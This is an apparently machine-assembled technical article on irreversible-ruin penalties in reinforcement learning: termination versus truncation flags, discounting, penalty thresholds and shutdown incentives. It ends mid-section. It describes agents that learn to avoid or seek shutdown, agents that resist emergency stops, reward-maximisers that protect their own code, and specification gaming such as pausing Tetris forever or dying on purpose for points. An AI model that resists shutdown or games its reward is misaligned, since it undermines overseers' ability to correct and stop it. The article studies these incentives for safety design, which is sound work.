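# Penalties for irreversible ruin and the incentives they give goal-directed agents

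## What is an irreversible-ruin penalty?

An irreversible-ruin penalty is a large negative reward that a designer attaches to a failure that an agent cannot recover from, such as bankruptcy, destruction or a forced stop. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In a simulator, such failures do almost no harm because the program resets the scene and tries again. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer* that a fall can damage a physical walking robot and that no reset undoes the damage. The simplest remedy is to subtract reward when the robot falls. The agent's behavior then depends a good deal on exactly which events trigger the penalty.

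### A delivery robot

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each successful delivery and loses 1 point per time step, down to a floor of 0. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, ending all its future deliveries. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. The example includes no separate penalty for destruction. Which route is better depends on how many trips matter, how much weight later deliveries receive, and what penalty, if any, the designer sets for losing the robot.

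In the standard vocabulary, the robot is the agent. At each time step it is in a state (where it stands, whether it carries a parcel) and takes an action (a move in some direction). The world then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a single number such as +100 or −1. If the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, this is a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state, such as "always take the safe route".

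The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step until it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a 100-point delivery 100 steps away adds about 37 points to the return. With γ = 0.9, it adds about 0.003, so it has almost no effect on what the agent does. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. For example, an agent that earns 5 points at every step forever has a return of 5/(1 − 0.99), or 500, with γ = 0.99. The value of a state is the average return from that state onwards. Learning usually aims to find a policy that makes this average as high as possible.

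An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave. Ruin means entering an absorbing state that counts as failure in the world. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) groups such states into a failure set and stresses that an agent can be doomed before it has failed. For example, a car can be moving so fast and be so close to a wall that no braking or steering will prevent a crash. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid ruin forever. Between trips, the delivery robot is always inside the kernel because the safe route carries no risk.

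### Three ways to write ruin into an objective

The most direct method is to penalize the agent for entering a failure state. Massiani and colleagues subtract a penalty p from the reward once, when the agent reaches the failure set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a variant in which the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives −C on entry and at every later step. With a discount factor γ, these repeated penalties add up to −C/(1 − γ), so when γ = 0.99, a C of 10 is equivalent to a single penalty of 1,000. Anyone comparing penalties across papers therefore has to check whether each is applied once or at every step. Choosing the size of the penalty is a separate problem, and *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest one that still produces safe policies.

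A designer can instead leave the reward alone and cap the probability of ruin. This ruin constraint is usually formulated as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its return while keeping a separate cost below a threshold. Massiani and colleagues use a discounted risk as the cost, which equals γᵗ if ruin comes at step t and zero if it never comes. Discounting is harmless when the threshold is zero, because only a policy that never fails can meet it. With a threshold above zero, a policy that is certain to cause ruin can still meet it if the ruin comes late enough. At γ = 0.99, for example, a policy that always destroys the robot at step 500 has a discounted risk of about 0.007, which satisfies a cap of 1%. A cap on the undiscounted probability of ruin would rule this policy out.

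Daneshmand and colleagues instead object that caps let the agent trade failures for return, up to a limit. That suits tasks where some failures are tolerable, but they want a physical robot to fall as rarely as possible. Their method keeps the task reward unchanged and hands control to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a designated safe region.

The remaining option is to charge nothing. The agent enters an absorbing state with a reward of 0 at every step, and what it loses is whatever it would otherwise have earned. Baumann and colleagues set up their robot this way. For the agent that earns 5 points a step, ruin costs the 500 points of future return. The same loss is still there when the designer adds a penalty: with p = 1,000, ruin costs that agent 1,500. So p is only part of the price of ruin, and the rest depends on how good the agent's prospects were. (If the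 prospects were bad enough, with more losses than gains ahead, the missing future is a saving.)

### Ruin, shutdown and the clock

A run can end for reasons unrelated to failure. A delivery robot's run ends in ruin if someone in a crowd destroys the robot, in shutdown if a dispatcher switches it off, and in truncation if its training simulator reaches a time limit. Ruin is bad in itself. Shutdown may mean that the robot was misbehaving, or that it was due for maintenance. Truncation gives no information about the state the robot was in.

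*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) formally models the dispatcher's case. Its standard example is a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car out of discomfort. An observer adds up costs for the car's actions, using a cost function that the agent cannot see, and the probability of a stop rises with the total along an S-shaped curve. After the stop, the agent sits in a terminal state with a reward of 0 until the episode would have ended. This is mathematically the same as the uncharged form of ruin, but it has a different cause, which the agent can learn from. The agent in the paper's method estimates the hidden costs from when stops do and do not happen, and on driving and simplified Atari benchmarks this worked better than adding a penalty for termination.

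Truncation is mostly a convenience for the researcher. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used open-source library of training environments, describes it as the case where the episode could have continued but time ran out. Ruin and truncation often occur in the same experiment. In *SafeExplorer*, for example, the theory treats a fall as absorption, and the simulations also cut off every episode at 1,000 steps.

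Treating a time limit as a true ending changes what the agent learns about risk. Towers and colleagues use the example of a car race with a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a true ending, a car that is bound to crash just beyond it loses nothing, so the best policy takes corners faster and less safely. If the finish line is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows the same effect with two states. The agent starts in A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that the agent cannot leave, with a penalty of −1 at every step. An agent that knows the deadline waits until the last step and then jumps, so it collects the reward and the episode ends before any penalty.

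The researchers also observed this in a simulated one-legged hopper. An agent given the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward and fall as the episode ended, to gain a little extra distance. A second agent was trained on episodes of only 200 steps, but with the time limit treated as an interruption, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

### One line of code

The mechanism behind these differences is very small. Most learning algorithms do not wait for a run to finish. After each step they revise the value of the state the agent has just left, aiming at a target: the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value. Researchers call this bootstrapping. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for Gymnasium, gives a common version of the calculation and labels it incorrect:

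```
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - done) * vf_next_state
```

The variable `done` is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 if it has not. For the agent that earns 5 points a step and whose next state is worth 500, the target is 5 + 0.99 × 500 = 500 while the episode continues. Once `done` is 1, the second term is dropped and the target is 5, whether the robot was destroyed, the dispatcher switched it off, or the simulator reached its limit while the robot was still moving and undamaged.

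For years, programmers normally wrote the line this way. OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, returned a single `done` flag and gave the reason for the ending separately, where many programmers never read it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that on 21 July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a standard learning algorithm) handled time limits correctly. Version 0.26 of Gym therefore split the flag into `terminated` and `truncated`. The maintainers had considered adding the extra information to `done` instead, but old code would have kept running with the mistake.

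The corrected line uses `terminated` instead of `done`, so reaching the time limit no longer sets the value of the future to 0. This doesn't settle how to classify ruin or shutdown. The documentation defines truncation as an ending caused by a condition outside the task as specified, and Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any ending that does not come from the environment. A shutdown by the dispatcher's switch could count as either termination or truncation. If the programmer flags it as `terminated`, the future is worth 0, as in the model of Tennenholtz and colleagues. If the programmer flags it as `truncated`, the algorithm keeps its estimate of the future and learns as if the robot had carried on.

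| Ending | Delivery robot | Future value with `done` | Future value with `terminated` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin | Someone in the crowd destroys it | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown | The dispatcher switches it off | 0 | 0 or the estimate, depending on the flag |
| Truncation | The simulator reaches its time limit | 0 | The estimate |

The same confusion can arise with penalties. A designer who has the crowd in mind but writes "subtract 1,000 when `done`" penalizes destruction, the dispatcher's switch and the clock equally. Splitting the flag does not fix this by itself, because a penalty on `terminated` may still cover the switch.

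### Careful, or hard to stop?

One prediction is that a large enough penalty for destruction makes an agent careful, so that a robot, for example, takes the safe route. Massiani and colleagues support this prediction by showing that, under fairly mild conditions, some finite penalty is enough to make every optimal policy avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable.

The rival prediction is that a heavy penalty makes the agent avoid being stopped. Even without a penalty, most goals give an agent a reason to stay on, because it must keep running to achieve them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) sums up this argument with a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise links much resistance to shutdown to agents' attempts to extend their lives for future gain. Leike, Martic and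 colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, add that an agent can also have an incentive to seek shutdown. If shutdown means a return of 0, an agent gains by preventing it when its expected future reward is positive and by seeking it when that reward is negative. A penalty on every kind of ending pushes the agent towards preventing shutdown in both cases.

The two predictions can both hold because they concern different choices by the same agent. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1,000 points whenever a run ends for any reason other than running out of time. This gives it a stronger reason to avoid both the crowd and the dispatcher. If the penalty applies only to destruction, the robot still has that stronger reason to avoid the crowd, but a shutdown only makes it miss its remaining deliveries. Being shut down may even raise its expected score, since a robot that has stopped making trips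 no longer risks being destroyed in the crowd. An observer who saw the robot choose the safe route could not tell from that choice which of the two objectives it had learned from.

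## Does an agent care about endings when there is no penalty?

With no penalty for destruction, the delivery robot risks losing only the reward from its future deliveries when it enters the crowd. The size of that loss depends on the discount factor, and at some ordinary settings the loss is too small to change the robot's route. It also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, because a run usually earns 0 after it ends.

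### The robot without a penalty

A successful trip through the crowd earns 100 − 10 = 90 points. The robot survives 99% of these trips, so each earns 89.1 points on average, compared with 100 − 20 = 80 for a safe trip. Baumann and colleagues use these averages to show that the route through the crowd looks better trip by trip, although a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

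Suppose the robot receives each trip's points at departure, and let D and S be the values of always taking the direct route and always taking the safe one:

D = 89.1 + 0.99γ¹⁰D, so D = 89.1 / (1 − 0.99γ¹⁰)

S = 80 + γ²⁰S, so S = 80 / (1 − γ²⁰)

The 0.99 in front of γ¹⁰ is the chance that the robot still exists when the next trip begins.

| Discount factor | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
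| 0.99 | 851 | 439 |
| 0.999 | 4,487 | 4,038 |
| 0.9999 | 8,108 | 40,038 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 8,910 | no limit |

The safe route becomes better once the discount factor γ reaches about 0.9992. On the direct route, the robot lasts 100 trips on average, or 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a point 500 steps away adds less than 0.01 to the return, so the result depends mostly on how fast each route earns points, and the direct route earns about 9 per step against 4. At γ = 0.9999, a point 1,000 steps away still adds 0.9, so the points the safe robot earns long after the other is gone still count. Without discounting, the direct route averages 99 successful deliveries, or 8,910 points, and the safe robot passes that total on its 112th trip.

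The future rewards lost to destruction can also be expressed as an equivalent penalty. At γ = 0.99, a robot that usually takes the direct route through the crowd would lose about 770 points from later trips if it were destroyed. With a 1% chance of destruction, the expected loss is 7.7 points per trip, while the direct route gains about 83. At γ = 0.9999, a robot that usually takes the safe route would lose about 40,000 points, so one trip through the crowd has an expected loss of 400 points and gains only 49. Neither penalty is written into the reward. Both come from the discount factor, which programmers often choose for unrelated reasons. For example, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) warns that a high γ can make value estimates much noisier when an agent learns from a fixed set of records. A programmer who lowered the robot's γ to reduce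 that noise would also make it choose the route through the crowd.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a more general version of this result. They studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run, and some related agents. At each step, such an agent acts and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. AIXI predicts percepts by weighing a huge class of programs, including some that stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter those out. As a result, the probabilities of all the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 3% as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no percept and never acts again.

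Their Theorem 5 connects this to absorbing states. Starting from any environment with missing probability, they build a second one that assigns that probability to a death percept, which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because a value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities and the death percept only adds terms equal to 0. So an agent whose designer never mentioned death acts as if death had a reward of 0.

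The next two results concern an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment and has an action that leads to certain, immediate death. That action is worth exactly 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at least one action has a nonzero value, that value is positive, so the agent avoids death (Theorem 7). If the designer shifts the rewards to lie between −1 and 0, staying alive has a negative value, so the agent chooses death (Theorem 8, whose proof assumes that every reward is strictly negative). An agent that has to learn the probabilities is harder to predict, because each risk it survives makes its environment look safer.

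Theorem 7 covers only certain death, so it implies less caution than it may seem to. The delivery robot's points are never negative, yet at γ = 0.99 its best route still goes through the crowd. Martin and colleagues also tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

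In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. It could instead represent ignorance, because some of the programs have stopped making predictions. In their example, action 1 safely earns 1 point. Action 2 earns 2 points, but each time it is chosen, there is a 1/2 chance that the run ends before the points arrive. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3.

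If the gap in the agent's model means ignorance, a pessimistic agent can fill it with the lowest possible rewards. The lowest reward here is 1, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy. If the lowest reward were 0, the two interpretations would give the same values. This dispute is about an idealized agent's model, and it doesn't affect a robot that a crowd can really smash.

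Some practical algorithms ignore the future that an agent loses when a run ends in failure. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which states tend to follow its actions by comparing observed futures. When failure ends a run, the steps that would have followed never enter the data, so an algorithm that compares only observed futures overestimates how well the agent will do. The paper corrects for this using one bit of information, whether the run ended in failure, and the correction improved both survival and success in navigation and locomotion tasks. An agent trained without it may give too little weight to endings, even when all its rewards are positive.

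### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number c to every reward usually changes nothing. If every run lasts T steps, each policy's return rises by

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the agent's choices affect the length of the run, the increase is c multiplied by the discounted number of steps that the agent survives. A positive c then favors policies that keep the run going, and a negative c favors policies that end it.

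For example, suppose the designer subtracts 4 points at every step while the robot is running, with γ = 0.9999. On the safe route, the robot runs forever, so it loses 4/(1 − 0.9999) = 40,000 points, and its value falls from 40,038 to 38. On the direct route, if destruction always comes at the end of a trip, the robot survives for an average of about 910 discounted steps, so it loses about 3,640 points, and its value falls from 8,108 to about 4,470. Subtracting the same amount at every step has made the direct route through the crowd the better one.

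If the designer also subtracts 4 points at every step after destruction, both routes lose exactly 40,000 points and the safe one is better again. Shifting the rewards by a constant therefore changes the agent's behavior only when the steps after destruction are left at 0.

The effect of discounting also depends on whether run length can vary. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers tasks that give a reward only at the end. If every run has the same length, discounting multiplies all returns by the same number, so it cannot change how policies rank. But if success or failure can end a run early, discounting favors policies that succeed sooner, even if they are no more likely to succeed.

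### When survival is the whole objective

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a case in which only the length of the run matters. The agents resemble AIXI, but each can reprogram its inputs through a device called a delusion box. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to set its reward to 1, the highest possible value, at every step. After that, nothing it achieves in the outside world can raise its reward, but it can still lose the reward because its code is part of the environment and other events can overwrite it.

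To make the argument precise, Ring and Orseau assume that only one other program, a "simpleton", can replace the agent's code. The simpleton makes the box give a reward of 0 from then on, so the agent receives 1 when its code is intact and 0 when it is not. They also define a survival agent, whose only goal is to preserve its original code. The two agents have the same utility function, so their best policies are the same.

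Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not prove it as a theorem, and their argument covers only an agent that already knows its environment. It also assumes that replacement brings a reward of 0. If the box could deliver at most 0 and the simpleton still received 0, the agent would have no reason to protect its code. The delivery robot is different because it cannot set its own reward to the maximum. It has to weigh survival against points, and at γ = 0.99 points outweigh survival. Ring and Orseau found that an agent rewarded for gaining knowledge also has a reason to survive but does not reduce to a survival agent, since intact code doesn't guarantee that it learns anything.

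### Imitation learning and the wrong zero

The same effect appears when nobody chooses the rewards by hand. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

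Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that these methods implicitly give the end of an episode a reward of 0. The positive formula therefore rewards agents for continuing, whatever the expert did. In their example, the expert takes two moves to reach a goal. The formula gives about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second and almost nothing for stepping back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of about 0.77, while a path that steps back once before finishing has a return of about 1.06 because the agent collects the first reward twice.

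Another test used the formula with no learning in the discriminator. The discriminator gave D = 0.5 for every move, so the agent received the same positive reward at each step. On the simulated one-legged hopper, this agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. Tasks where staying upright earns most of the points can therefore be misleading tests of imitation methods. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

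Negative rewards cause the opposite problem, because agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent's moves from the expert's, so a reward formula that allows both signs gives mostly negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues solved both problems by having the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state too. But their method represents every ending as the same state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. A robot arm would then receive the same reward for ending the episode by finishing its job as for ending it by some mishap.

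Recent papers still report these faults. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers whose episodes end when they collide or leave the road. The learned rewards were typically negative, which they say often drives agents to end the episode as fast as possible. Earlier work added 5 to every reward to prevent this. Konstantinidis and colleagues found a fixed constant unsatisfactory because rewards fall as the discriminator improves, leaving the drivers less reason to avoid a crash. They instead adjust the constant after each training round to keep the average reward at a chosen level.

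*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a shift in the opposite direction for robot manipulation, where an episode ends when the robot succeeds. Positive rewards encourage the robot to keep collecting them and never finish, so the remedy is to subtract the maximum reward and make every reward negative. That shift suits the robot's task, but it would encourage the simulated drivers to crash. The 2025 ventilator study avoided the problem differently. It spread a reward for days off the ventilator over every step, which would normally favor longer episodes, but the reward it chose shrinks to 0 as an episode approaches its maximum length.

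### Pausing, looping and dying early

The best-known examples come from games. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that played Nintendo games by searching for button presses that raised certain numbers in the console's memory. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before it would have lost and never resumed. The program used search rather than reinforcement learning, but the same comparison explains the pause. Every way of continuing led to a loss, while pausing kept the numbers where they were.

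CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* describes a boat in a racing game that scored the most points by circling endlessly in a harbor, repeatedly setting itself on fire, without finishing the race. The game gave points along the way, so finishing would have stopped the boat from collecting more.

In the game Road Runner, agents learned to die on purpose. *Trial without Error* (2017) explains that an agent that loses a life at exactly the right time repeats part of Level 1. It earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Because losing the life returned the agent to a familiar and profitable part of the game, it was not ruin in the sense of an absorbing state, although the researchers classed it as a catastrophe. They were training a separate program to block fatal moves, and they warned that an agent exploring at random could find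 ways of dying that the program did not recognize.

### Clocks, caps and emergency stops

Treating a time limit as a true ending also distorts the value estimates of an agent that cannot observe how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues explain that the agent's learning target for a state includes future rewards on most visits but excludes them when time runs out there. The estimate therefore settles between the two, at a level that depends partly on how the agent behaves. For example, if an agent stays in one place for a whole 100-step episode, 1% of its steps there end the episode, but none do if it always moves on before time runs out.

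One experiment demonstrated the effect on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move lost the agent 1 point, and every training episode stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a true ending learned to head for the nearest goal. An agent that still counted the rewards it expected after the time limit learned to head for the larger goal, even from squares too far away to reach it in one episode. In another test, with γ = 1, a hopper that had no information about the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright.

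A real deadline should change how much risk an agent takes. Pardo and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in a queue that earns 1 point for reaching an exit and nothing for a collision, which ends the run. Waiting moves the car forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80% but causes a collision 10% of the time. (The calculations here assume that the car otherwise stays in place and that there is no discounting.) One slot from the exit with one step left, the car should overtake, because 80% is better than 50%. With two steps left, waiting and then overtaking if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, while trying to overtake on both steps succeeds 88% of the time. Waiting is the better first move even without a collision penalty, because a collision on the first step would remove the chance to reach the exit on the second.

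Length caps cause a similar problem in training language models. Developers train many of these models to reason by having them write out solutions, scoring the final answers and reinforcing what worked. A cap, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), stops any answer that runs too long. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the system penalized these cut-off answers by default. This could penalize sound reasoning just for being long, and leaving cut-off answers out of the training update made training more stable and improved accuracy. Such systems usually compare several answers to the same question and don't estimate the value of an unfinished one, so they cannot simply follow Pardo and colleagues' recommendation to use such an estimate in place of the rewards that the cutoff removed.

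Later results were mixed. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that penalizing cut-off answers made the model use tokens more efficiently without limiting its later improvement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that leaving them out of training helped with a cap of about 8,000 tokens but hurt with one of about 32,000. One likely explanation is that short and long caps cut off different kinds of answers. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that a cap of 8,000 tokens cuts off much reasoning that is long but sensible, while a cap of 20,000 mostly cuts off unproductive answers. A penalty does some good with the longer cap because the model really had failed to finish.

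Leaving the answers out can also fail. In a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a large share of the good answers hit the cap, so this rule discarded most of the data and learning stalled without an error message. Raising the cap solved the problem.

The same choice arises when something other than a time limit interrupts the agent. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, notes that if a collision ends the episode, the value the car learns includes only rewards up to the first collision.

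Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, came close to isolating the effect. They began with a policy for a simulated lunar lander and let a supervisor trigger an emergency stop. In one set of runs, they gave the stop a reward of 0 and marked it as a true ending. The zero reward should have left the policy roughly as it was, but the policy learned to avoid stops, and its success rate at landing collapsed. The loss of future reward had acted as a penalty and outweighed everything else the policy was supposed to preserve.

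In their main method, Pronovost and colleagues therefore mark a stop as a truncation and discourage it with an explicit reward of −1. They can weigh the effect of this penalty against the rest of the objective.

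## How large must a penalty be before the best policy avoids ruin?

If an agent can avoid ruin for certain, some finite penalty will make its best policy do so. The size needed depends on how soon failure follows the fatal mistake, how strongly the agent discounts the future, and how much reward it earns between the mistake and the failure. In small examples, the required penalty ranges from zero to more than 200,000 points.

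### The point of no return

A penalty can prevent a car from crashing into a wall only if it influences the car's last decision inside the viability kernel, while braking would still work. Once outside the kernel, the car can at most change how soon it crashes.

The usual definition of the kernel assumes that each action has one predictable result, and recent papers adapt it to uncertainty. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a state in the kernel only if the agent can avoid failure however an adversary disturbs it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the agent to survive a fixed number of steps with high probability.

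The worst-case definition rules out the delivery robot's direct route, because an adversary would make the crowd destroy the robot on its first trip. If the designer instead requires a 95% chance of survival, a robot that always takes the direct route meets the standard over five trips (95.1%) but not over six (94.1%).

### A finite threshold

Massiani and colleagues prove their main theorem by comparing the value of leaving the kernel with the value of staying in it. Suppose that an agent outside the kernel always fails within T steps. The penalty p is then still at least pγᵀ after discounting. The rewards that the agent can collect before failing are bounded, so a designer can lower the value of every state outside the kernel as far as necessary by raising p. A policy that stays in the kernel never incurs the penalty, so its value does not depend on p. At some finite p, even the best way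 of leaving the kernel has a lower value than the worst way of staying in it, and no optimal policy leaves.

Once the penalty p exceeds the threshold, raising it further only lowers the value of the doomed states, so every larger penalty also works. The optimal policies never incur the penalty, and among such policies only the original reward matters. The penalized problem therefore has the same solutions as the constrained problem, in which the designer forbids failure and the agent maximises the original reward. In theory, the agent earns as much reward under a penalty of a million points as under one just above the threshold.

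In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_exit − r_stay)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

R is the highest reward per step in any doomed state, so the first term is the most the agent could collect after leaving the kernel. The second term is the immediate gain from the step that leaves the kernel, where r_exit is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel and r_stay is the lowest reward for one that does. This gain comes one step before everything else in the formula, so the formula divides it by γ. V_min is the lowest value that the best safe policy has anywhere in the kernel, and it represents the safe future that the agent gives up. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for the discounting of the penalty.

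The formula compares the best case that ends in ruin with the worst case that avoids it, even if no single state offers both. The penalty it gives is therefore always large enough, but a smaller one may also work.

Suppose each step earns 1 point on a doomed path and 0.5 on a safe one, with γ = 0.9. The safe future is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If failure comes within 10 steps, the doomed rewards add up to at most 6.86 and the fatal step adds 0.56, so leaving the safe path gains up to 2.42 before the penalty. Discounting reduces the penalty to about 35% of its size, so the threshold is about 7. If failure can take 50 steps, leaving gains up to 5.51, but discounting reduces the penalty to about 0.5% of its size, so the threshold is about 1,070.

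| Discount factor | Failure within 10 steps | Within 50 steps | Within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1,070 | 209,000 |
| 0.95 | None needed | 118 | 1,760 |
| 0.99 | None needed | None needed | 39 |

Short-sighted agents need very large penalties because they discount most of a distant penalty and value the safe future they would lose less. That future is worth 50 points at γ = 0.99 but 5 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, with failure at most 50 steps away, the loss of future rewards is enough to keep the agent in the kernel even without a penalty.

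This suggests penalizing mistakes as early as possible. If one unsafe state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the earlier one. For example, a designer could penalize the car as soon as it is going too fast to stop, instead of when it hits the wall. But this requires some knowledge of where the kernel ends, which designers rarely have.

### When staying safe is expensive

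A longer view does not always lower the threshold. In another example from the same paper, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing points. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and falling takes 1.

The paper measures the robot's foresight by a time constant τ, where γ = e^(−1/τ). For a robot at the near edge, the formula gives a threshold penalty of about 59 at τ = 0.2, 4.4 at τ = 1 and 5.4 at τ = 10, approaching 6 as discounting disappears. The threshold is high for a very short-sighted robot because it gives little weight to a penalty that comes only at the end of the fall. It rises again at longer τ because a far-sighted robot counts everything it loses by crossing the shelf, which makes falling relatively more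 attractive.

Reward design can change the threshold even more. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When they gave a reward of 1 for holding the target position and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough. When they instead rewarded being near the target height at any speed, the satellite could earn the reward while moving too fast to recover, and the necessary penalty rose to 111. A third design subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, which lowered the reward in some safe states, and the penalty had to be at least 136.

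### The delivery robot with a penalty

The theorem does not strictly cover the delivery robot, because the crowd destroys it only by chance. But the safe route carries no risk, so the same comparison works. If the robot pays the expected penalty at departure, when it also receives its points, always taking the direct route is worth

D = (89.1 − 0.01p) / (1 − 0.99γ¹⁰)

The value of the safe route stays the same. The two routes have equal value at a penalty of about 892 when γ = 0.999 and about 4,312 when γ = 0.99. With any larger penalty, the robot takes the safe route.

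The two penalties differ by a factor of almost five, but the total loss from destruction is nearly the same in both cases. For a robot that otherwise takes the safe route, one trip through the crowd gains 47 to 49 points, including the value of arriving 10 steps earlier. The trip carries a 1% risk of destruction, so the loss from destruction must be about 100 times that gain for the safe route to be better. Lost deliveries account for part of this loss, and the penalty has to supply the rest.

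| Discount factor | Price of destruction needed | Covered by lost deliveries | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4,709 | 397 | 4,312 |
| 0.999 | 4,890 | 3,998 | 892 |
| 0.9999 | 4,908 | 39,998 | None |

Very large penalties are harmless here only because one route is perfectly safe. If that route also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the robot on each trip, a penalty above about 800,000 would make every delivery lose points on average, and the robot's best policy would be to stay at the depot. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance when no policy can rule out failure, and they suggest a limit on risk for such tasks.

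### When failure follows quickly

The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure, so it stays small if failure always comes soon after the fatal mistake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* relies on this. A car, for example, never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. If every unrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps, and all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the paper shows that a safe action always beats an unsafe one when

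C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this per-step penalty is equivalent to a single penalty of only about 11 points.

With γ = 0.9 and the rewards of 0.5 and 1 from the earlier example, the single penalty is 4.3 for H = 10 and 960 for H = 50. The formula of Massiani and colleagues gives 7 and 1,070. Most of the difference arises because H starts at the unsafe action, while T starts at the first doomed state, one step later. With H = 11 and H = 51, the difference is exactly 1, which is the reward that their formula still allows on the step of failure.

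The near-future bound is easier to use because it needs only the range of rewards and a horizon. The paper's algorithm learns a model of the environment and updates C from the rewards it has seen. It trains partly on imagined runs of 10 steps, so it can encounter some failures in the model before they happen in the environment. The researchers tested it on four simulated robots that could fall or flip over. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would already have rewarded safety. The algorithm earned competitive rewards with fewer violations than several other safe learning methods. But its guarantee depends on the horizon, so if a doomed state can take 50 steps to fail, a penalty calculated for 10 may be too small.

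### The Minmax penalty

Both bounds assume that actions have predictable results. *ROSARL* allows random results and considers tasks that end in either a safe goal or an unsafe state. Its Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are.

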